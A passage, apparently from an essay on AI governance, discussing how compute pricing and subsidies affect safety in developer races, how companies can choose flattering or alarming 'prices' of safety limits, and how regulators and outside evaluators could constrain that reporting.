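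Policies that change prices can have surprising effects in a race between developers. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023) finds that, among similar competitors, more expensive compute makes development safer only if performance scales faster than safety as spending grows. It also finds that subsidising a developer that is much more safety-conscious than its rivals typically helps, but subsidising one that is only somewhat more safety-conscious often makes a disaster more likely. A policymaker can't tell which case applies from a shadow price at current spending. They would need to know how safety and performance change with spending over the whole range that the policy would affect.

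### Choosing which price to report

Anyone who reports a price can choose among many correct figures. In the running example, a company that opposes a 4% limit could say that the limit lowers accuracy by 12.8 points, or that each further point of safety lowers it by 1.6. A company that wants praise for the same model could report an average loss of 0.8 points per point of safety, or say that accuracy fell only 5.6 points from its previous release. The choice of training method can change the price even more. To make a rule's price look high, a company could train all the weights instead of using LoRA, which made the average price for Llama more than 40 times as high in experiments by Mou and colleagues.

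A developer has more incentive to overstate the price if regulators use reported prices to set limits. The developer might also have a reason not to look for a better method.

Regulators can reduce this freedom by fixing the harm measure, capability tests, baseline and budgets before training begins. It would help even more if developers published the harm and accuracy of every model they trained near the limit, including those they rejected, because readers could then calculate whichever shadow price they needed. Somebody also has to check that the list is complete. Amodei has proposed that frontier companies give outside evaluators roughly the same access as employees, and Lifland supports the idea. Evaluators with that access could look for unreported training runs and repeat the calculations that need less compute.
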